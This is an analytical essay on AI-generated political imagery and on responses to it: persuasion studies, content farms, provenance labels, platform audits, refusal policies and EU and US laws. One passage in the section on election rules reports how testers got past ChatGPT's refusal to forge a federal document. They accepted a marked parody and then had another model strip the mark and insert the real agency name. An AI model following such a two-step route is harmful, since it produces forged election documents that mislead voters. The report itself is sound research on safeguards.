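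An obviously unreal picture might still shape attitudes through emotion. Someone who repeatedly sees a politician shown as a toad or a crying loser may come to associate her with disgust or weakness, and a fact-checker has nothing to correct because the picture makes no factual claim. Such pictures may also change what people think is acceptable. When a president mocks protesters this way, his supporters learn that they can do the same, and everyone can see that they have learned it. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, told Fortune that official posts give other powerful people permission to share unlabelled AI content.

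Klincewicz and colleagues propose a more elaborate mechanism, which Fines Schlumberger summarises as a five-step loop. Threatening or emotional content first captures a person's attention, then leaves traces in memory that persist after a correction. The operator measures how the person has changed, uses the result to choose new messages, and sends more of them. Clark and Lewandowsky's results partly support the claim about memory, since people relied on a confession they knew was fake. But the targeting steps require detailed data about each person, and a picture that a president posts to everyone doesn't use any.

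The best test of whether AI images persuade people comes from another subject, climate change. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 Americans. Participants read a call for climate action, either alone or with an AI image of a disaster, such as a flooded city. They then rated their willingness to make personal sacrifices, such as accepting higher petrol taxes, on a seven-point scale.

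The first two experiments included simple, schematic drawings. In the first, people who saw one averaged 4.6, compared with 4.2 for those who read only the text. This difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the second experiment found no significant effect of either kind of image. Realistic images made people more frightened, sad and guilty, which was associated with greater willingness to make sacrifices. But these images also made people feel pressured, which made them angry and less willing. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

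The third experiment used only realistic images. Willingness to make sacrifices averaged 4.9 among people who took the image for a photograph, 4.3 among those who suspected AI or weren't sure, and 4.8 in the text-only group. Bünzli and Eppler conclude that suspicion reduces willingness. However, the first two groups were based on people's own answers, and those who suspected AI may have been less willing from the start.

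A fairer comparison combines everyone who saw an unlabelled image, because the researchers assigned people to that condition at random. Only 148 people took the image for a photograph. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the combined average was about 4.5, roughly 0.3 points below the text-only group. The images therefore seem to have backfired, but by less than the gap between believers and doubters suggests.

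People in these experiments were asked to give something up. Viewers of slopaganda are usually asked for much less, often only to laugh at someone they already dislike, so supporters may resist it less. Openly imaginary pictures can also persuade when they show something attractive. Bünzli and Eppler cite an earlier study in which AI pictures of car-free American cities increased support for sustainable policies.

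AI may be more persuasive in conversation than through images. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to an AI model had sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments that included petitions. In a conversation, an AI model can answer a person's particular objection, which an image can't do.

Slopaganda can also harm its maker. In April 2026, Trump posted an AI image of himself that resembled Jesus healing a sick man, then deleted it after conservative Christians called it blasphemous. He said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. People can find a picture blasphemous without thinking the scene happened, so Al Yafai and El-Kholy go too far when they see the anger as a sign that his supporters now take his AI images literally. But the episode is good evidence that an obviously invented image can affect how people feel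 about a politician.

Speed probably matters more to a government than low cost. The White House could always afford an illustrator, and it already has a huge audience. A generator lets its staff respond to the news within minutes and post many pictures without worrying much about any one of them. But an unknown supporter who makes Lego videos might not make them at all if they cost more.

### Imitated support and buried posts

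People often judge a cause by how many others seem to support it. An operator who runs many accounts can exploit this by making one opinion look like many. If she has 50 accounts and each posts two original pictures a day, she needs 3,000 pictures a month, which cost about $39 at medium quality. Reposting the same picture was always free, but users and platforms can easily spot copies. Image generators let her give each invented supporter a different face, home town and handmade placard.

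She still needs accounts that the platform doesn't remove and people who see their posts. Coordinated groups can supply some of that attention without AI images. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found that one such group made 21% of the reposts of an account affiliated with Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist organisation. Cheap AI images would make a group like this look more varied, but it would still need to get the accounts some other way.

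Facebook has a related problem with content farms, businesses that post large amounts of low-quality material to attract followers. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) describes AI-generated images and videos of disabled veterans, prisoners of war and American troops in combat. In one video, an AI-generated soldier asks viewers to remember that he was "someone's son" if he stops coming home. The video came from America's Honor, an account that began posting in July 2026 and had more than 113,000 followers by early October.

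Viewers who take these soldiers for real people may get a false idea of what troops think about the war with Iran. The follower count may also mislead them, since some followers could be automated and others may have only wanted to show respect for a soldier. But the farms' operators may not care about the war. Fines Schlumberger describes an investigation by the non-governmental organisation Reset Tech, which found that the great majority of slopaganda operators had no political aim and wanted to make money from divisive posts that attract clicks. Such operators would probably switch to another subject if soldiers stopped being profitable.

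Large volumes of AI images could also bury other posts. How far they do so depends on their number and on how much attention each one gets:

AI share of views = r × w ÷ (1 + r × w)

Here *r* is the number of AI posts per non-AI post, and *w* is the average views of an AI post divided by the average views of a non-AI post. In the Canadian election data, *w* was about one-seventeenth. At that ratio, AI posts would have to outnumber the others by about 17 to 1 to get half of the views. A feed that ranks posts by popularity therefore does a lot to protect established accounts.

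That protection doesn't extend to a search page that shows the newest posts first, where *w* could be close to 1. Someone looking for photographs of a rally an hour after it began might have to scroll past hundreds of fake ones. A genuine photograph from a new account is also more likely to be missed than one from a large newspaper, because the account has no established audience. These harms are plausible, but the evidence on fake soldiers and coordinated reposts doesn't measure what viewers missed as a result.

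Fact-checkers face a similar problem, because each check takes time they could spend on another claim. AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). If Full Fact's staff has not grown to match, some false claims that don't involve AI may be going unchecked.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that people could mislead the public cheaply long before image generators existed. For example, someone can invent a riot by putting a new date on an old photograph of a real one. This costs nothing, and the photograph has no malformed hands or garbled signs, which can reveal an AI image. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports Full Fact's conclusion that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication.

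The 2024 elections supported this view. A journalist who had helped plan a fact-checking service for that year's British election told Press Gazette (*Politicians’ claims rather than AI fakes*) that newsrooms had expected a huge rise in AI fakes but had not seen one. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half of the cases they reviewed from around the world involved no intent to deceive, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

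Another sceptical argument is that demand for fake news is limited. Schiff and colleagues summarise research suggesting that fake news makes up a small part of most people's news, and that its readers tend to be strong partisans. A fake that confirms what its viewers already think changes few minds. The low view counts for AI images in Canada suggest that limited distribution reduces the effect further.

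Even if fakes rarely persuade anyone, parties may have little reason to avoid them. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) surveyed and ran experiments with 7,635 Americans for *Deceptive Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Elections Strengthen Support for AI Ban*. People strongly disliked deceptive uses of AI in campaigns, but learning that a party had used AI deceptively did not substantially lower their opinion of the party. The deception may damage opinions of AI instead, since learning about it increased support for stopping AI development. A party can therefore save money with a fabricated picture while much of the harm falls on others.

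Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has weakened the argument that AI fakes are rare. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the charity suspected AI in four of its published checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. The charity says it wasn't trying to measure the change rigorously, and fact-checkers may look harder for AI once they expect to find it. Still, the increase is large, and AI advertising also grew in the 2026 midterms.

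Harm may not rise in proportion to the number of fakes. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examines 112 false or misleading items from January 2025 to March 2026, which were seen tens of millions of times in total. The analysts judged that 46 of them (41%) had real potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as violent unrest, fraud or damage to someone's health, and that the other 66 had little or none. The items are not a representative sample, and the analysts rated potential harm rather than tracing what viewers did afterwards, so the figures can't show whether AI images are changing political outcomes.

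There is more support for the sceptics' doubts about persuasion. In Bünzli and Eppler's experiments, realistic AI images had no clear advantage over text and sometimes did worse. Clark and Lewandowsky found large effects on judgements about strangers, but a single fake would probably change opinions of a well-known candidate much less.

The argument about distribution is weaker when the source is a government. Unlike an anonymous forger, the White House already has an audience, and reporters will repeat what it posts. The sceptics' evidence from 2024 also came largely from counting or reviewing AI fakes, which can't detect harm from false claims that real images are fake. Such a count would leave out the photograph of the graves in Minab, for example, because it was real.

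## Labels, provenance, refusals and disclosure laws

Companies and governments have mostly responded to misleading AI images by marking them, refusing to make them, or limiting who sees them. A good response reduces a particular harm without making it much harder for ordinary people to make political pictures. A rule against forged photographs of ballot boxes may be worth having, but it is less useful if it also stops a student from drawing a legislator as a toad.

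### How a picture carries its origin

Content Credentials are a signed record inside an image file. The image service records how it made or edited the picture and adds a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Software can check the signature, so a forger can't change the record without detection or sign another picture in OpenAI's name. The standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

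The record is stored in the file, not in the visible picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploading, resizing or converting a file can also remove or break it.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that software can detect. A screenshot copies the pixels, so the pattern can survive. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, to its images. OpenAI claims only that SynthID resists "most modifications". A watermark also holds less information than a signed record.

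Some generators add neither kind of mark, and people who run open-weight models at home can leave marks out. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore gives no verdict on a picture without marks. This means it can't counter the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real pictures as fake. Finding no AI mark in the photograph of the graves in Minab would not have proved that it was real. A signature from the camera would be better evidence, but few witnesses have a camera that adds one, and someone photographing soldiers may not want a record of the device in the file.

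Asking a chatbot whether an image is AI-generated may be worse than having no answer. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the chatbots his team tested often identified AI images as real, including images the chatbots had made themselves.

### How many AI images get a label

Platforms look for these marks in uploaded files and add a visible label when they find one. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Drowning in AI Slop* by making 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and posting them from empty accounts. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable marks, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled eight of nine still images, while TikTok and X each labelled four. TikTok missed a ChatGPT image that had both Content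 Credentials and a SynthID watermark.

The platforms also stripped most of the original marks from the files, except those OpenAI's and Google's own tools can detect. Someone who downloads a picture and reposts it elsewhere may therefore share a file with no readable credentials.

The publication Indicator had run similar tests in October 2025 and March 2026. The table also includes Rijsbosch and colleagues' count of deepfakes that other people had posted.

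| Audit | Material | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 test images and videos on five platforms | 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 test uploads on four platforms | 61% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes found by searching for sensitive topics | 33% |

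Labelling seems to be improving, although the tests used different generators and platforms. Some failures come from incompatible standards. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta recorded their origin in a different metadata field.

The 33% for existing deepfakes is the most relevant figure, because the people who posted them may have removed the marks. It is based on only 43 deepfakes, 14 of them labelled, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

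The deepfakes in their sample had a median of 160,000 views, far more than a typical AI post in the Canadian election data, partly because the researchers collected posts that the platforms were recommending. Many viewers could have missed a label, since Instagram showed 40% of its AI labels only in the post's description.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

The labels in the two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues lowered belief in misleading posts and also made people less willing to share them. The effect on sharing was smaller, at 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, and the labels had no clear effect on willingness to comment.

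*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which labeling content only as AI-made had little effect on people's intentions to engage with it, while a warning about possible harm did more to discourage them from sharing misinformation. Platforms can add the first kind of label automatically, but the second requires someone to judge whether the post is misleading. A Social Science Research Council review of 24 publications, covering 33,801 participants, found that labels modestly reduced credibility on average, but results varied widely. Corrections worked more consistently when people saw them before the false content.

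Labels can also make unlabelled posts more believable. In another study described in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. A liar could exploit this trust in unlabelled images by posting a real photograph with a false date, which will never get an AI label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar "implied truth effect" for credibility warnings. The effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

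A simple formula gives the overall effect on belief in misleading AI images:

average change in belief = (1 − c) × U − c × L

Here *c* is the share of these images that platforms label, *L* is how much a label lowers belief, and *U* is how much the absence of a label raises it. If *L* is 0.25 standard deviations, as in the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, and platforms label a third of the images, the benefit disappears once *U* reaches 0.125. If they label 61%, it disappears once *U* reaches 0.39. Partial labelling could therefore do more harm than good, though the size of *U* on a real feed is uncertain.

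Labels can also hurt honest users. If a tenants' group illustrates a real eviction with a labelled AI picture, people may doubt the eviction happened. Explaining the choice can help. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study in which people responded better to AI news images when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money, though they still trusted it less than if it had used a photograph.

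A platform can also label a genuine photograph as AI-generated by mistake. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube told users they could not remove AI labels, and that only one of the three offered an appeal. YouTube has since let creators remove labels from its new detection software, but not those based on more reliable evidence.

### Rupublicans and the rules on public figures

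Refusing to make an image can prevent a deception entirely, but it can also block satire. In April 2023, news outlets reported on Rupublicans, an Instagram account that posted AI pictures of anti-LGBTQ+ politicians in drag. One showed Florida Governor Ron DeSantis in a library as "Rhonda Santy", with a caption mocking book bans. The account's creator and his husband said they wanted to make people laugh about a serious issue.

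The project used Midjourney, which banned images derogatory to a community but allowed this kind of joke. In *Seeing Seeds Beyond Weeds*, Stapleton, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared Midjourney's rules with OpenAI's, which prohibited images of public figures and defined harassment to include "mocking" an individual. They concluded that OpenAI's rules prohibited the project, but they don't report that anyone tried to make the pictures with DALL·E and was refused.

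Stapleton and colleagues argue that such a rule isn't neutral, because it protects powerful politicians from the people their laws affect. They are right about the effect, but a company that allowed mockery only of oppressive politicians would have to decide which politicians are oppressive. It can avoid that decision by allowing satire of all politicians.

At first, companies became stricter. OpenAI said DALL·E declined requests for pictures of real people, including candidates, before the 2024 US election. PBS reported that Midjourney had blocked images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In a watchdog group's tests, Midjourney had produced election disinformation 65% of the time, compared with 41% across the four tools tested.

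In March 2025, OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures, citing satire and political speech among the benefits, and let people opt out of being depicted. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. ChatGPT users could therefore probably make pictures like the Rupublicans series today, unless the politician has opted out. Opting out makes sense for a private person, but a governor could use it to avoid ridicule.

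Image generators still differ in which public figures they will depict. For CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), researchers asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all of them, Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half. Google's Gemini, previously one of the strictest, had begun allowing realistic images of Trump and Biden.

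### Rules for elections

OpenAI bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that the ban covers images and applies to everyone, not only official campaigns. The ban includes personalised advertisements and fake testimonials, so it addresses the harm from invented supporters. It also appears to prevent the campaign that wanted 1,000 different pictures from generating them. OpenAI doesn't say how many images count as "scaled", so a fan who posts a daily joke about a candidate can't be sure the posts are allowed.

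A narrower measure may work better. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company now produces cartoons instead of realistic images when users ask for pictures of election interference. A cartoon of someone stuffing a ballot box can still make a political point, but people are much less likely to mistake it for evidence.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that its filters catch most prohibited political images. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, 0.35% of political prompts designed to break the rules led to a prohibited image reaching the user, compared with 1.06% for the previous model. These are one and three failures among 282 prompts, too few to establish an improvement. The test also didn't measure how often the filters blocked acceptable satire. OpenAI lists "religious satire" among the content its system should guard against, which could affect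 someone mocking Trump's picture of himself as a Jesus-like healer.

Outside testers had more success getting round the safeguards. Norden told Hendrix that every image tool his team used made at least some deceptive election images. ChatGPT refused to forge a federal document about election fraud but offered a marked parody from the "Department of Hypothetical Security". The team accepted, then got a faster ChatGPT model to remove the mark and insert the real department's name. These tests came before the September image model and the cartoon rule.

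A determined forger can also switch services if one refuses. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy, and that Google's election statement didn't describe safeguards against using Gemini to make deceptive images. Someone making one joke is more likely to give up after a refusal than someone planning a fraud, so strict rules at one company may stop more satire than deception.

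### Europe's transparency duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to put machine-readable marks in their output. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that they did so. According to the law firm Cobalt, these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed other parts of the Act.

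Generators already on the market had four more months to comply with the marking rule, which now applies to them too. Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026) gives their deadline as 2 December 2026. Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL.

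The disclosure duty places a fairly light burden on satirists. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. European Commission guidelines issued in July extend this to things that could plausibly exist, but generally exclude things that defy nature, such as dragons. A realistic AI image of an invented rally would therefore count as a deepfake, but a toad in a suit would not. For obviously satirical works, the Act requires only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

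People acting in a purely personal capacity don't have to disclose deepfakes. This protects ordinary users from fines, but Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that it could exempt much of what people post on social media. For example, a supporter might be able to post a fabricated picture of a rally from a personal account without the label that a party's staff would have to add. Platforms could fill this gap. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and lists prominent labels as one optional way to do so.

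### State election laws and the courts

The United States has almost no federal law on AI in political advertising (Axios, *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed disclosure rules and a ban on deceptive AI content about federal candidates.

States have done much more. Gueorguieva and colleagues count 26 that passed laws between 2019 and 2025 banning deceptive AI election content or requiring people to disclose it. Nearly all the disclosure laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. The disclosure laws apply to the public as well as campaigns.

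The laws have had no clear effect on how much AI content campaigns use. The researchers compared candidates before and after their state's law took effect, using candidates in other states to account for changes over time, and found no overall difference. Federal candidates used slightly less AI under these laws, but the researchers caution that the laws may not be the reason. The study counted all detectable AI content, so it could have missed a drop in deceptive images. Most of the AI ads that researchers found in the 2026 midterm campaign had no disclaimer.

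Some of those ads may not have needed a label, because many states have looser rules for obvious satire. These rules can cause disputes. New York Democrats asked officials to investigate an AI ad by a Republican candidate for governor because it lacked a label. The candidate said the ad was satire.

Courts have objected to laws that burden satire too heavily. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, which banned materially deceptive election content and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign video, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The law required the label's text to be at least as large as any other text in the video, so the label would have filled the screen in Kohls's parody.

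The same judge struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He ruled that it conflicted with a federal law protecting platforms from liability for what their users post. These trial court rulings don't bind judges in other states, but they suggest that a narrow law against realistic deception is more likely to survive than a broad one that covers jokes. CJR reported that Newsom later posted AI videos of a cartoonish JD Vance.

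Another Californian law, the AI Transparency Act, puts the duty on companies instead of speakers. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies to add metadata identifying their generators' images as AI-made. Norden complained to Hendrix that the law doesn't make companies use marks that other companies' tools can read.

### Limits on reach and payment

Platforms can also restrict how images spread, whether or not anyone finds them deceptive. A daily posting limit, for example, would stop one account from filling a rally's search results with hundreds of pictures. It would not affect most people, since the average person who shared AI images on X during the 2024 campaign posted about one a month. But it would do very little against an operator with 50 accounts that each post twice a day. To stop that operator, the platform has to find out that one person controls all the accounts.

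Withholding payment should work best against content farms, most of which want money rather than political influence. *Seven platforms, one rule*, published by Compare the Cloud, reports that platforms have begun to restrict earnings from some AI-generated content. These restrictions cost a protester nothing and wouldn't affect a government or party that pays for its own propaganda, but they could hurt a cartoonist who uses AI and lives on advertising income.

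The case for automatic labels is stronger for paid ads than for ordinary posts, because the platform already reviews each ad and the advertiser can afford to comply. According to Compare the Cloud, Meta began automatically labelling AI-generated ads on Facebook and Instagram in June 2026, and advertisers can't opt out.

Platforms can also show AI posts to fewer people. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that about 9% of the moderation decisions Instagram reported to an EU database between January 2025 and September 2026 were about synthetic media, and that almost all of these removed or demoted the content. The database doesn't show how many of the posts were harmless satire.

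OpenAI has suggested that platforms use provenance marks when deciding which civic posts to recommend. Demoting every marked image would favour people who removed the marks over those who left them in place. Under a fairer rule, platforms would check marked images that look realistic and are presented as showing real events.

### Propaganda with nothing to hide

Labels do very little against openly unreal propaganda, because viewers already know that, for example, Trump did not drop excrement on protesters from a fighter jet. Knowing that AI made a message doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read arguments about public policies, which moved their opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those given an authorship label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly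 change how persuasive the messages were. The study used text, so results for pictures could differ, but a picture that works through ridicule or disgust doesn't depend on viewers thinking it is a photograph.

Laws against deception mostly don't cover this material either, and a law broad enough to ban it would probably ban the Rupublicans pictures as well. Refusals have the same problem, since a generator can't easily distinguish a president mocking protesters from the reverse. The remaining option is public criticism, which is slow and unreliable but doesn't stop anyone else from making a joke. A label would not have made the Jesus picture less offensive, but Trump deleted it after public criticism.
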